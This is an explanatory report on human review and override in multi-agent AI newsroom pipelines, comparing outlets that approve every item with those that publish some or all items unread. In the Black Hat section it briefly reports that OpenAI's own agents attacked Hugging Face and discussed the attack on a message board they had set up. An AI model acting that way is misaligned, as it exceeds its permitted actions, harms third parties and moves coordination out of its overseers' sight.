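# Human override and review in multi-agent newsroom pipelines

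## How a newsroom pipeline works and where decisions are made

A newsroom pipeline is a chain of AI agents and ordinary software that takes a news item from source material to publication. An agent here is a language model with a task, tools and permission to work on the task by itself. One agent may search council websites, another may write the draft, and a third may compare the draft with its source documents. Gupta (2026), in *AI at work*, similarly describes newsroom agents as systems that carry out a sequence of tasks with limited human intervention.

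Most newsrooms that use AI do not have a multi-agent pipeline. In *Why your AI survival plan should start with a smile* (2026), Katya Gorchinskaya, a media consultant and former journalist, analysed 725 cases of AI adoption by media outlets in 80 countries. Most of them automated a single repetitive action or helped a person with existing work. Gorchinskaya also runs Jindex.ai (or J·Index), a public database of such cases. By late 2026 it had recorded about 30 outlets built around AI agents, according to *Inside the rise of AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents* (Kahn, 2026). *What 3,326 documented AI cases reveal about how little AI has changed* (Langer, 2026) reports that 35 of the database's 3,326 cases came from organisations that had reorganised their business around AI.

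That is about one per cent of cases, not of newsrooms, because a single reporter who starts using a transcription tool counts as a case. The count would probably miss an outlet that doesn't disclose its automation. The number of outlets is also a poor guide to output. In *Katya Gorchinskaya*, an interview in La Nación, Gorchinskaya describes most of these outlets as small start-ups, often the work of one person, but adds that some operators manage dozens or even hundreds of titles and that some of the experiments have already closed. She also calls the journalism bad at best, but offers no measurement to support this impression.

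Earlier newsroom automation relied on templates. From 2014 the Associated Press published quarterly earnings stories with software that inserted company figures into prepared sentences, and publishers used similar programs for sports results and earthquakes. A template for local politics might read, "The council approved a budget of [amount] by [number] votes to [number]." An editor could approve that sentence once for every item that used it. Errors came from wrong data or from cases the template's writer had not foreseen, such as a tied vote. A language model composes new sentences each time, so an editor who approves its instructions has not approved what it will write later. Newer pipelines therefore check each draft separately, and it matters who makes the final decision in that check.

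### A budget vote from source to reader

Suppose the council of Harnby, an invented town, meets on a Tuesday night to set its budget. In papers published a week earlier, officials proposed a tax rise of 4.9 per cent. At the meeting, members cut this to 3.9 per cent and adopt the budget by 21 votes to 17. The council posts a video the same night and the minutes ten days later.

*Retrieval.* Software checks a list of sources on a schedule, fetches whatever is new and passes on the raw text, ideally with its address and the time of capture. Moj Kraj, a Croatian local-news platform, follows more than 2,000 sources, including municipal websites, according to Arab 48's *الذكاء الاصطناعي يدخل غرف التحرير* (2026). Meeker, the editor of the Brooklyn outlet Bushwick Daily, lists scrapers (programs that copy web pages), a database that can search text by meaning, and a set of agents in *Prose Is Dead.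 Local News Isn't*. The typical failure at this step is an incomplete or outdated record. If the software collects the Harnby budget papers but skips the video, every later step will rely on the papers' figure of 4.9 per cent. On social media, the opening post of a thread often lacks the context. Ryan Merket, who founded the US technology outlet RuntimeWire in May 2026, says in *How I Built RuntimeWire* (2026) that his software therefore collects the author's whole thread, up to about 50 posts.

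*Selection.* An agent narrows the candidates to a shortlist. In Merket's account of his own system, the software first drops anything older than about 48 hours. A small, fast model then takes up to 25 candidates at a time, sorts them, removes duplicates and scores the rest. At the Italian outlet Redazione Zero, two agents running on models from different companies gather news independently each morning, and automated checks then filter the results. Mistakes at this stage are hard to notice because a discarded story leaves no article for anyone to complain about. A 48-hour limit could exclude the Harnby minutes if the software counted from the date of the meeting, and no later check would bring them back.

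At the drafting stage, the writing agent receives the chosen candidate, its source texts and style instructions, and passes on a headline and an article. Language models can produce fluent statements that no source supports. The Harnby draft might contain an invented quotation from the council leader, or describe a 21–17 vote as unanimous. It might also get every figure right but call the smaller rise a "tax cut". One defence is to constrain the writing itself. Carrier Atlas' *Editorial Standards*, the published rules of a small trade outlet, require verbatim quotation and reasoning grounded in the sources.

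*Verification.* The draft then goes to a verifier, an agent or program that checks its claims against evidence. A simple verifier searches the source text for each quotation, character by character. A more ambitious one splits the article into separate claims ("the rise is 3.9 per cent", "the vote was 21 to 17"), looks for a passage relevant to each, and asks a language model whether the passage supports the claim. The verifier passes on a verdict or a score. Moj Kraj tests its articles for accuracy, language, tone and neutrality. A verifier depends on the evidence it receives, so evidence missed at retrieval is also missing from this check.

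At publication, software adds a web address, tags and a picture to the cleared draft, then puts the item live at once or places it in a queue. Anything added after the draft is cleared goes unchecked. Il Sole 24 Ore's *The newspaper without journalists* describes an AI-generated Italian site that illustrated a story about Corsico, an inland town near Milan, with an artificial view of the sea. Late edits create the same problem, which Carrier Atlas prevents for quotations by rerunning its quote validator after every change by a person or an AI.

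The last step, distribution, turns the article into a post, a newsletter entry or a podcast segment. Merket says his pipeline also makes and narrates a video. Each version is shorter than the article and may lose a qualification that kept it accurate, and an email stays in the inbox after the outlet corrects its website. Other companies may also carry the item, and some want to know how the outlet made it. Microsoft's *MSN AI content policy* distinguishes AI text published with no further human intervention from AI text that a person reviewed, approved or edited.

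### Holds, errors and overrides

A verdict has no effect until something acts on it. A gate is a point in the pipeline that an item cannot pass until a check or a person allows it, and a hold is a decision at a gate to stop an item from being published. At Redazione Zero, the verifiers themselves block an article when they detect a fault. Merket told Kahn that RuntimeWire holds a story if the evidence is thin, nobody can verify the account, or the outlet cannot attribute a central fact to a source.

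The verifier can fail in two ways: it can pass an item that contains a material error (a false pass) or stop a sound item (a false hold). An error is material if it would mislead a reader about something that matters, such as a tax rate. The Harnby budget papers can cause either failure. If the writing agent took 4.9 per cent from the papers and the verifier compares the draft with those same papers, the figures match and a false story goes out. If the writing agent took 3.9 per cent from the video, the verifier finds a conflict with the papers and holds a true story.

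Many gates use a threshold: the verifier scores each draft, and the gate holds any that score below a set value. In an invented example, 10 of 100 drafts contain a material error. At a threshold of 0.7, the gate holds 6 of the 10 faulty drafts and 5 of the 90 sound ones, so 4 faulty drafts reach readers and 11 drafts wait for review. At 0.9, it holds 8 faulty drafts and 20 sound ones, so only 2 faulty drafts reach readers, but 28 drafts wait. Whoever sets the threshold therefore also determines how much work the reviewer has. If the reviewer is short of time and releases all 28 together, the 8 faulty drafts among them also reach readers, and the stricter threshold has prevented no errors. The error rates of real verifiers would have to be measured.

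An override is a decision that replaces the verifier's. It can release an item that the verifier held, or stop an item that the verifier passed.

An editor who watches the Harnby video, hears the amendment carried and releases the 3.9 per cent story has corrected a false hold. But if an editor releases a story that was rightly held, a material error reaches the public after the system had flagged it, and the outlet will have trouble explaining the decision. Because news loses value by the hour, editors are mostly under pressure to release.

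Stopping an item that passed carries less risk of misinforming anyone. If the editor is wrong, Harnby's residents learn about their tax bill late, or from someone else, and the outlet can usually still publish once it has settled the doubt. But someone has to spend time reading every item, including those the system has marked as sound. The person who can stop items could also bury a true story for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. A newsroom could sensibly give the powers to stop and release items to different people, or let anyone on the staff stop an item but only a few release one.

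### Where a person can decide

Software can do all of the steps above without anyone handling the individual item. People still make decisions about the process, and outlets differ in which decisions they leave to people.

People make the earliest decisions when they write the rules. Emilio Salmeri, the publisher of Redazione Zero, does not select or approve stories, but he has banned crime reporting, court reporting and medical advice. According to Arab 48, the rules also normally require two independent sources for each story. Merket says his responsibility begins before an article exists and includes choosing what the system may publish automatically. Setting the verifier's threshold is a similar decision because it determines the outlet's trade-off between publishing errors and delaying stories.

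A person may also choose the story. RuntimeWire reported a disclosure OpenAI made at a security conference before much larger outlets did. Merket spotted the disclosure in a live transcript, gave the transcript to his agents and judged the story newsworthy himself. The first version appeared about six minutes after he supplied the transcript. In La Nación's *Ryan Merket*, he says that the scoop still depended on a person recognising the news, checking it against the background and deciding that it was ready, though this is his account of his own success.

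The next step is review before publication, in which a named person reads and approves the item. Carrier Atlas says that a member of staff does this for every article. Under RCTV's *AI Policy*, the owner of this small publication personally reviews only articles that name living individuals, criticise identified third parties, make legal, financial, health or safety claims, or could touch the owner's other business interests. Routine coverage goes out without individual review. Under such a policy, a Harnby story that named the council leader would wait for the owner's approval. It is less clear whether a tax figure alone counts as a "financial claim", and a person or agent has to sort the items before the policy can apply. The clause on business interests also gives the power to block a story to the owner, who has the strongest motive to block it.

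In review after publication, people examine public items through sampling, complaints or monitoring, and correct or withdraw them where needed. Salmeri keeps for himself the power to correct or withdraw items and to reject a reader's objection, and he promises a reply within 48 hours.

These decisions differ in how many items they cover. A rule or threshold governs hundreds of items that nobody has seen yet, while an approval covers one item that somebody has read. An outlet where a person only writes the rules can claim human control, as can one where a person reads every line, so readers need to know which decision the claim refers to. Reading every line also takes work. Ezra Eeman, who leads the AI in Media initiative at the publishers' association WAN-IFRA, says in Gupta's report that newsroom AI tools still need prompting, checking and editing, and that they often add steps to the work.

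Opinions differ on whether a person must read every item before publication. Laura Zelenko, the head of editorial standards at Bloomberg News, told Columbia Journalism Review that nothing there gets published without human oversight. Salmeri publishes without prior review by design. *Template for a public newsroom generative AI policy* (2025), from the US journalism institute Poynter, allows some unreviewed AI output, such as chatbot answers, if the tools have safeguards and editors monitor them regularly.

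Part of this dispute is about facts: how many material errors an automated check misses, how many of those a human reviewer would catch, and how much of the harm a correction can undo once people have read the item. The rest is about authority and duty: who may release an item the verifier has held or stop one it has passed, who is responsible for an item no one read before publication, and what a pipeline that works in a demonstration still needs before an outlet can trust it to publish every day.

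## The case for an editor's approval of every item

Many established newsrooms use AI for some of their work but want a person to review the result before publication. Tobitt (2026), in *AI in journalism*, a running list of AI mistakes for the trade publication Press Gazette, quotes the Wall Street Journal's version of this rule: "Work that includes AI inputs is reviewed by a journalist before publishing." The Financial Times is stricter. Its editorial code bars generative AI by default from writing articles or any other content for readers, and exceptions must meet set conditions and be approved.

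Both papers had to apply their standards to opinion columns written with AI in August 2026. Ricardo Hausmann, a Harvard professor, had used AI to condense a draft before sending it to the Financial Times, which later added a note that its code prohibits AI in the writing process. Less than two weeks later, the hedge fund billionaire Stanley Druckenmiller confirmed that he had used AI on a column for the Journal, whose opinion editor defended the column as Druckenmiller's "genuine opinion". The Financial Times' editors had worked on Hausmann's column before it ran, so a ban on AI writing evidently depends on editors knowing how the author produced the text. A rule requiring a journalist to review the text can work without that knowledge, provided the journalist reviews everything.

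According to Columbia Journalism Review, most newsrooms with AI policies ban generative AI for writing and image creation. The New York Times allows it for tasks such as brainstorming headlines, but in TheWrap's *After a Rocky Year, Newsrooms Push Deeper Into AI*, Zach Seward, who directs the paper's AI initiatives, calls the published article a "red line". The British magazine publisher Future forbids its editorial teams to generate new articles with AI, though they may use it to shorten finished articles written by people. At the US investigative outlet ProPublica, staff must review any work that involved AI, and they treat AI-generated material as "unverified source material", so a reporter has to confirm an AI summary independently.

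Other statements commit newsrooms to less review than they seem to. Nathalie Malinarich of the BBC told Reuters that there is "always a human in the loop", but that phrase does not specify how much of an item the person reads. In a statement that appears in AllSides' *How News Sources Are Using AI*, the Associated Press commits its editorial staff to reviewing AI-generated descriptions of video footage before publication, but this commitment does not cover articles. Terms like "staff" and "a human" also do not identify who approved a particular item.

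### Two newsrooms where editors approve AI drafts

Journal Métro, a local news site for Montreal and Quebec City, relaunched in October 2025 and uses AI openly. Its editor-in-chief and only human hire, Olivier Robichaud, verifies each AI draft before publication, according to *AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents are already publishing news* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). (An AI drafted that article too, and Abu-Fadel edited it.) Journal Métro's *Politique d'utilisation de l'IA* (2025) gives the editorial team final responsibility for accuracy and relevance, which for the AI drafts means Robichaud. The AI has its own author page, *Agent IA*, but that byline does not identify the person who approved the text.

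The site published more than 1,300 reports and about 120 videos in its first year, according to *1 an du nouveau Métro* (Robichaud, 2026). Robichaud thanks four contributors for their help with Quebec City, culture, personal finance and property, and elections, so he did not produce all of this with AI alone. The reports average about five per working day. Assuming an editor needed 20 minutes for each, a figure that is not Robichaud's, approval would take under two hours a day. At Moj Kraj, the Croatian platform, 20 to 30 drafts clear the automated threshold each day, and one person reading at the same pace would need seven to ten hours.

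One editor can therefore approve every item at Métro's volume. The arrangement is also fragile, because nobody checks Robichaud's approvals, and if he falls ill the site must either stop publishing AI drafts or publish them unread.

In October 2025, the US business site Business Insider created an author page for its AI. The page made human staff "responsible for the overall quality, including accuracy and fairness", according to *Business Insider to begin publishing AI-authored stories* (Roush, 2025). A month-long pilot followed in December. *Business Insider launching AI pilot for “quick news stories”* (Roush, 2025) includes the full staff memo from the editor-in-chief, Jamie Heller. Staff gave a custom version of ChatGPT a piece of news and a selection of articles from the site's archive. The tool drafted a story in the house style from that material alone, and a Business Insider editor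 then revised it. The site planned to publish a few stories a day under the byline "Business Insider AI News Desk", with a disclosure that AI had created them and a person had edited them.

The subjects included obituaries of chief executives, politics briefs and the latest lottery jackpot. Heller told TheWrap that further reporting on these stories wouldn't necessarily "add a ton of value". The design makes an editor's job easier, since the editor can compare a short draft with a small set of known articles. It doesn't protect against an archive article that was wrong or is out of date.

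According to Heller's memo, the company wanted to learn how to improve the tool, how other teams might use it, and whether it freed staff for more distinctive work. A count of the errors that editors removed, and of those that readers found later, would have been more useful for judging the approval step. Business Insider already had some reason to collect these figures. In August 2025 it had removed two freelance essays that appeared to be AI-written, after publishing them under the name of an author whose identity it could not verify. An approval rule is worth the effort only if reviewers catch a good share of such problems.

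### Why the approval comes before publication

An article can affect people within minutes. David Higgerson, the chief content officer of the British publisher Reach, gives an example in Press Gazette's *AI in the newsroom at Reuters, Reach, Independent and Metropolis*. Reach gave its drafting tool a 35-page planning document about replacing a mill with industrial units. A line on page 33 revealed that the local café would also go, and the tool put this at the top of its draft. Reach published the story on Facebook, and the woman who runs the café appears to have learned of the plan from it.

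Higgerson was describing what the tool could find, and the story was real. But a correction could not help the café owner, because the story was accurate. An editor who thought of her before publication could have phoned her, told her the news privately and perhaps got a better article from the call.

False items can do damage quickly. The New York Times attributed a quotation to Pierre Poilievre, the Canadian opposition leader, that was actually an AI summary of his views. Readers had no way to tell that he had not said those words. The case also counts against relying on approval alone, since the error appeared in a newspaper that does not let AI write its articles.

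A verifier that compares a draft with its sources would probably have stopped the Poilievre quotation, but it would have passed the café story because the claim was in the document. Supporters of approval put most weight on cases like the café story, in which every sentence has a source and the article is still unfair, misleading or legally dangerous. Suppose the leader of Harnby council once promised to freeze the tax if the government kept up its grant, and the government then cut the grant. A draft headed "Leader breaks tax promise" could accurately quote only the first half of the promise and give the correct rise of 3.9 per cent. A claim-by-claim check might find no errors, but an editor who knew about the grant would see that the article was misleading and would want the leader's reply before publishing it.

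Software can look for some of these problems too. *Mediahuis trials use of AI agents to carry out 'first-line' news reporting* (Tobitt) describes a test at the Belgian-based publisher, which has about 25 titles. Agents choose and write routine news, then check it for factual and legal problems, and a person reviews the finished story and publishes it. If a legal agent works even moderately well, the case for approval has to rest on the need for somebody to decide what to do about a warning, rather than on the broader claim that software can't detect legal risk. A lawyer's letter may be worth risking for an important story about a mayor, but not for a minor one about a shopkeeper.

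A simpler argument is that the systems make too many mistakes. Ezra Eeman of WAN-IFRA told Gupta in early 2026 that fully autonomous systems remain unreliable. A few months earlier, Hugo Larochelle, the scientific director of the Canadian research institute Mila, compared AI to an intern who still needs training, guidance and plenty of fact-checking, according to World Press Freedom Canada (2025). This argument weakens as models improve, but the need for someone to weigh a warning, or to think of the café owner, depends much less on the error rate.

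### Someone to ask

A person who has approved an item can explain the decision to a reader, a colleague or a court. The Conseil de presse du Québec, the press council that hears complaints about Quebec news outlets, made a related point when it considered two websites with AI-generated content in *Les sites dont le contenu est généré par intelligence artificielle* (2026). It reasoned that professional ethics apply to people's work and not to AI models, which have no conscience for a moral sanction to act on. It ruled that neither site was a news outlet. One of them, Montréal-Minute.com, listed no owner, team or contact details, and its only named author did not seem to exist anywhere else, so readers had nobody to ask why it had run a story.

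The council went further with the other site, JournaldeSherbrooke.com. It counted against the site both its admitted use of AI to write and produce news and its lack of original content. By that reasoning, an editor's approval might not be enough to turn an AI draft into journalism, which could be awkward for Journal Métro in the same province.

Readers can have a person to question even when no editor has approved an item. Ryan Merket told Kahn that every RuntimeWire byline is his because he answers for every story. In Britain, *Does AI-generated content change editorial standards?*, guidance from the press regulator IPSO, holds publishers responsible for what they publish whether or not AI was involved. Approval adds someone who can account for the particular item. Merket can explain why he allowed a type of story to go out automatically, but he cannot explain why he thought a particular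 story was fair if he did not read it.

This advantage disappears if the outlet does not know, or does not reveal, who gave the approval. In September 2026 the US site Cleveland.com ran a story under the name of Kaitlin Durbin, a reporter who was on her honeymoon and had neither written nor reviewed it. Tobitt reports that the story is now credited to the site's "Express Desk", which uses AI tools and says staff review and edit its content. Even if staff did review this story, the original byline pointed readers with questions to the wrong person. A newsroom that requires approval so that someone is answerable for each item should at least record the approver's name with it.

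Editors often add that the public expects this care. Malinarich linked the BBC's precautions to concern about what AI might do to public trust. A Pew Research Center poll from spring 2025, reported by TheWrap, is consistent with that concern. Roughly half of US adults expected AI to have a negative effect on news over the next 20 years, and 10 per cent expected a positive one. But the question was about AI and news in general, so someone worried about fake videos or journalists' jobs might give the negative answer and have no opinion on whether an editor should read a lottery report. To find out whether readers value an editor's approval, a survey would need to offer them the same AI-written item with and without it, and preferably mention the delay it causes.

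### The answer to the charge of cost

The "infinite amount of interns" that Larochelle spoke of would need a great many supervisors. The Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture* draws on interviews with 20 newsroom leaders, experts and academics in 13 countries. Almost all the newsrooms still regarded human oversight as their main safeguard, but several people described the strain on those who provide it. Sannuta Raghu, head of AI product at the Indian outlet Scroll, said that staff now go through AI-assisted text with a "fine-tooth comb", even when they would otherwise have been comfortable publishing it, and that this tires them.

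Scroll responded by limiting how much AI-assisted output its staff have to review. The most direct reply to the objection that reviewing every item takes too much work is that a newsroom should produce less if its editors can't read everything. Business Insider followed the same logic in running only a few stories a day. A limit also makes editors less tempted to clear a backlog without reading it.

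Another reply is to keep AI to tasks whose output an editor can check quickly. The Wall Street Journal puts three AI-written bullet points on some articles and tells readers that an editor checked them (Roush, 2025). The editor only has to compare the bullet points with an article the newsroom has already edited. After floods killed more than 100 people in Kerr County, Texas, the Journal's reporters used AI to search years of transcripts from county commissioners' meetings, according to an account by Tess Jeffers, its head of newsroom AI, for Digital Content Next. A reporter can check any passage the tool finds against the transcript. Confirming that the tool missed nothing would mean reading the whole archive, but a missed passage leaves the article less complete without adding a false claim.

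Some publishers also argue that savings elsewhere pay for the editors. Mediahuis hopes that automating routine news will free its 2,000 journalists for interviews and original reporting, and its head of AI strategy has reported "very encouraging results". The chief executive of The Independent said at a Press Gazette event that editors who use its AI tools, always with human oversight, are "six times more economically productive" than those who don't. Both companies are making claims about their own projects, and economic productivity doesn't measure how carefully anyone read the articles.

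These replies work better for a newsroom that already has editors and can choose what to leave out than for a place without a local paper. If one editor can approve five items a day and the Harnby budget vote is the sixth, residents get no story about their tax bill, and the omission will not appear in a list of corrections.

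## The case for publishing some or all items without prior approval

An outlet whose editor has time to approve only five items a day could publish a sixth unread. Operators of automated outlets defend two versions of this practice. Some have a person read only the items that could do serious harm and let software publish the rest. Others have nobody read any item before publication, and people only write the rules and handle complaints.

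### Reading only the risky items

RuntimeWire, Ryan Merket's outlet for news about start-ups and AI, lets its software publish some stories before he reads them. Merket likens its main agents to an assignment editor, a reporter and a copy desk. Every 30 seconds the software looks for sources that are due to be checked, including court databases, company filings and web forums. The US magazine WIRED reported in August 2026 that Merket usually reads a story before it goes out. But if the agents decide that it poses few legal risks, an AI editor publishes it and Merket reads it afterwards. His name is on the story in both cases.

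Other descriptions of the process suggest more human control. In *A replay of the "are bloggers journalists?" debate but with AI*, Ingram quotes an email in which Merket promised "a human editor making the final call". Gizmodo's *An AI-Powered News Site Scooped Human Journalists. Now What?* quotes the claim on the outlet's ethics page that the pipeline "starts and ends with people". A reader would probably take either phrase to mean that a person had approved every story.

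In the same email, Merket claimed that RuntimeWire had published 1,627 articles in its first 11 weeks, or about 21 a day. He put this at 2.3 per cent of the 71,796 stories the system wrote in that time. The low percentage is weak evidence of careful fact-checking. If the 71,796 includes candidates the system dropped as old or duplicated before drafting, many of the rejections had nothing to do with accuracy. Even if every one was a finished draft, the percentage doesn't measure how many of the 1,627 published articles were wrong.

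### The Black Hat story

RuntimeWire's best-known article came from a surprise OpenAI talk at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas. The talk was about a recent attack by OpenAI's own AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI disclosed that the agents had discussed the attack on a message board. Merket was not at the conference. According to Gizmodo, he was scrolling through X when he saw a photo from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, with a QR code for the talk's live captions.

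Merket gave the transcript to his agents during the talk. They checked it against official material and earlier records of the attack. The article was online about six minutes later, more than three hours before WIRED's, although other outlets had reporters in the room.

Merket judged that the disclosure was news and, as he told Kahn, decided that the public record was strong enough to publish. RuntimeWire gained its three hours because software researched and wrote the story quickly, not because it skipped approval, so the example is a weak argument for publishing without it.

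It is less clear how closely Merket read the article. Ingram puts it at about 1,500 words, which most people would need about six minutes to read. If the first version was that long, Merket can't have read all of it carefully in the time the agents gave him. The article had a typo in its subheading. WIRED also found it strange that the story focused on the agents rebuilding a message board rather than on their having created one in the first place. A verifier would have had no reason to object to that emphasis. Ingram, who has covered technology for many years, still thought the article was clear and better than many that people write.

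### Sorting by type and by score

Tucson Daily Brief, a local outlet in Arizona founded by veteran technology journalist Nicholas De Leon, handles items differently depending on their type. According to Abu-Fadel, it automatically publishes routine summaries from RSS feeds, the machine-readable lists of new items that many websites provide. What De Leon calls a "live AI reporter" drafts accounts of town council meetings, and he edits and fact-checks every one.

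De Leon estimates that these drafts are about 90 per cent ready for publication. The remaining work could be light polishing or correcting a wrong tax rate, which would do more harm if left unedited. The advantage of his rule is that no agent has to judge how risky a particular council report is, because he reads every one. He does not review the feeds this way, so safety depends largely on which ones he has chosen. A feed of library events is safer than one of police announcements, which may name suspects.

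The Croatian platform Moj Kraj relies on scores. Software engineer Tihomir Jauk founded it to cover small communities, and it now follows more than 124 of them. Its sources include municipal websites, utility companies, and traffic and weather notices. According to a summary of Kahn's report, an AI first checks whether each source's rules permit its material to be used this way. Of about 100 drafts a day, 20 to 30 pass the platform's automated tests.

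A draft can score well and still be risky to publish. A smooth draft about a mayor's expenses could pass, while a useful notice about a burst water main fails for clumsy language. The neutrality test has a similar limit, because a draft based only on a municipality's announcement can be neutral in tone and still give only the municipality's side.

An outlet can prevent more harm with the same editing time by matching review to risk, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 100 drafts clear the verifier at a Harnby news site in a week. Ten of them accuse somebody of something or affect people's money, and the other 90 cover roadworks, fairs and library hours. Four in every 100 drafts of either kind still contain a material error, and the site's editor has time to read ten drafts and catches every error in them. Ten drafts picked at random would contain 0.4 errors on average, as would the ten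 sensitive ones. Either way, an average of 3.6 errors reach readers, but reviewing the sensitive drafts stops the errors that would do the most damage.

If errors were more common in sensitive drafts, perhaps because such stories are more complicated, the editor would also catch more errors by concentrating on those drafts. The site would still have to accept publishing some mistakes about roadworks. A resident who drives to a closed bridge may find that reasonable if the site used the time to get its story on the tax bill right.

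### Redazione Zero and its charter

At Redazione Zero, no person reads any article before publication. Its publisher, the software developer Emilio Salmeri, calls the project experimental. Two agents gather the news using models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The system chooses and writes its stories under a public editorial charter. After the verifiers pass or block the articles, a final agent writes an editorial explaining the day's choices.

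The charter bans crime reporting, court reporting, medical advice, information on dosages and anything that would make a minor identifiable. Salmeri told Kahn that he put the strictest rules where his own responsibility is greatest. The rules act as a kind of review by subject, keeping out sensitive stories that Merket and De Leon would handle by reading them.

This is safer, but it leaves gaps in the coverage. If prosecutors charged the leader of Harnby council with taking bribes over the budget, a site with this charter could report the tax rise but not the trial. The boundaries between subjects are also unclear in some cases. A story about a shortage of judges might count as court reporting or as politics, and at Redazione Zero an agent would have to decide which.

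The rule that a story normally needs two independent sources works only if the system can tell whether they are independent. Two websites may both have rewritten the same press release, or one may have copied the other. AI-written news makes this harder. Nicholas Diakopoulos, who runs the Computational Journalism Lab at Northwestern University, told WIRED that in a forthcoming study he and a colleague tested AI tools such as ChatGPT and Claude on four topics, and the tools turned up AI-written sources 16 per cent of the time. If one automated outlet publishes an error, another could therefore use that story as its second source. Using models from two companies gives little protection if both find the same pages.

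Salmeri alone rules on corrections, withdrawals and readers' challenges, which the site promises to answer within 48 hours. "The system writes, but it does not rule on its own conduct," he said, according to Abu-Fadel. But Salmeri also wrote the charter, so he rules on readers' objections to his own rules.

Redazione Zero has published four corrections. One involved what Abu-Fadel's AI-drafted summary calls a "misinterpreted fact-check". That could mean an agent misread somebody else's fact-checking article, for example by repeating the claim the article had debunked, in which case the remedy would be better reading of sources. It could also mean the system misunderstood the result of its own check, which would call for a more reliable link between verifier and gate.

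WIRED counted three corrections at RuntimeWire among nearly 2,000 stories. These figures don't establish an error rate, because an outlet can only correct mistakes somebody has noticed, and a small site has few readers to notice them. There appears to be no independent audit of the accuracy of Redazione Zero, RuntimeWire, Tucson Daily Brief or Moj Kraj, and Kahn's report draws on interviews with the people who run them. An outside check of even 200 randomly chosen articles against their sources would be a better measure of accuracy than the number of corrections.

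### Reviewers that are also agents

Some outlets describe a chain of editors but say little about the people involved. The Dissent, a site about San Francisco that BlackRock employee Dakota Carrasco runs in his spare time, gives its agents names and personalities. Its city hall reporter, Bex Connolly, is meant to be "skeptical without being snide". The site has six desks and two editors, all of them agents, and it promises to show who wrote and reviewed each story. Ingram thinks named agents make it easier to notice when one behaves differently from the others. But the named reviewer is also an agent, and Carrasco does not put his own name on the stories.

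ProofPress, an Italian platform with 12 specialised agents and some 4,000 sources, offers a different kind of reassurance. According to Rusconi's *AI agents and cryptographic hashes*, it produces a reliability report before publication and then seals the article with a cryptographic hash. A hash is a short code that software computes from a text, and changing even one character produces a different code. Readers can use it to check that nobody has altered the article since the system sealed it.

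Andrea Cinelli, who is behind the platform, says it makes news "true, transparent and fake-proof". The hash can support only part of that claim. If the system sealed a Harnby story that wrongly gave a tax rise as 4.9 per cent, the hash would prove only that the figure had not changed since. The story's accuracy would depend on the agents' checks, for which Cinelli gives no error rates. He also says that the human being "controls and coordinates everything", but the human tasks Rusconi lists are setting the editorial line, tone and sources and supervising the AI, none of which requires anyone to read a particular article. Cinelli says two major Italian publishers are testing the system.

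### What the outlets hope to gain

Speed is the most obvious benefit, and it matters most when nobody is available to approve a story. Merket was at his screen during the OpenAI talk, so his decision to publish can't have added much delay. If the captions had appeared while he was asleep, the story would have had to wait for him or go out without his approval. Ingram points out that Bloomberg can charge tens of thousands of dollars for its terminals because some customers need news immediately, and he expects a market for six-minute scoops that could move share prices. Diakopoulos is not yet convinced that AI-written news sites have much of an audience.

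Merket himself qualified the argument for speed, telling La Nación that a few minutes' lead is worth nothing if the story presents uncertain claims as certain, and that he would rather lose a scoop than publish something he could not defend. Speed is also a weak reason for Redazione Zero to publish without prior approval. It gathers its news once each morning, so an hour of human review before publication would make little difference to most of its readers.

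The coverage argument fits Moj Kraj better. According to Arab 48, Jauk told Kahn that traditional media do not always have the time and resources to follow small local sources. Moj Kraj publishes 20 to 30 items a day for more than 124 communities, so each community gets one about every five days on average. No publisher is likely to employ a reporter for so few items. If the realistic alternative is no coverage, a reader may accept a higher risk of error, at least for news of a water cut or a road closure. The trade-off would be worse if the automated site took readers or advertising from a local paper that sends reporters to meetings.

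Automated publication is cheap. Merket says RuntimeWire costs him about $100 a day, or less than $5 for each of its 21 daily articles, not counting his own time. Carrasco puts the cost of The Dissent at under $1,000 a month. Reviewing each RuntimeWire article for 20 minutes would take an editor seven hours a day, and the editor's pay would probably become the largest expense. Low costs do not guarantee a profit, however. Abu-Fadel reports that Tucson Daily Brief is not yet profitable.

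An outlet could also use traffic to choose which stories to read. Merket counted 205,000 article pageviews in RuntimeWire's first 11 weeks, an average of 126 per article. He says that some stories get almost no traffic while the hits reach tens of thousands of readers, so the typical article must have far fewer readers than the average suggests, and a mistake in it misleads few people. But an outlet learns which stories are popular only after publishing them, so popularity is more useful for deciding what to reread than what to approve.

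Fixed rules may also produce fairer decisions than a person would. Merket told WIRED that his agents had found some real scoops about start-ups by searching company websites. He said he retracted the stories, which were accurate, when the companies asked, as a favour from "founder to founder". A system that followed a public charter would not grant such favours to people in the industry, and readers could compare its decisions with its rules.

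The charter at Redazione Zero does not remove this problem, because Salmeri can still withdraw an article. A language model also does not always apply a rule the same way. A ban on dosages is easy to apply consistently, but two similar drafts may get different scores for neutrality. If a rule is badly written, applying it consistently produces the same mistake in every story it covers.

The remaining argument is that people should spend their time on hard cases. De Leon can fact-check a council report because he doesn't have to read every item from the feeds. Merket says RuntimeWire also does investigations that deliberately take longer. One story he promotes is about an Apple engineer who claims the company fired him for refusing to send customers' device identifiers to AT&T. Under Merket's own rule, an accusation like that against a named company would presumably go to him before publication.

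Automation can also let the operator do something unrelated to journalism. Ingram recounts that Merket ran the site through phone messages while camping in Big Bend National Park and published more than 80 articles that week. This is impressive engineering, but it is less persuasive as evidence that automation frees people to do difficult journalism.

### If an agent misjudges the risk

Reviewing only risky items fails when the system classifies a risky item as routine. At RuntimeWire, agents make that judgement, and readers would be the ones to notice a mistake, after the story was published. If the Harnby site's software classified 2 of the 10 sensitive drafts as routine, the editor would not see those 2 before publication.

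Another weakness of RuntimeWire's test is that legal risk differs from harm to readers. A system that checked for legal risk could publish Harnby's false tax figure of 4.9 per cent without review because it libels nobody, although thousands of households might plan around it. The same system might hold an accurate story about a bribery charge for human review because lawyers are more likely to take an interest in it.

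Merket replies that he made the important decisions earlier, when he set the standards and the rules for holding weakly sourced stories. He told Kahn that a wrong or unfair story is "my problem to fix". He also publishes notes on how the outlet made its stories, so readers can see which work was human and which was automated. These measures help with weak evidence and accountability, but they don't help much when strong evidence supports a story that an agent has wrongly classed as harmless.

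This reply is in some tension with what Merket told La Nación, where he listed deciding whether a story is ready to publish as one of the points at which human judgement is indispensable. He has delegated that decision to an AI editor for stories with few legal risks. He could answer that a threshold is a human judgement made in advance, but then a lot depends on how well he foresaw the stories it would apply to.

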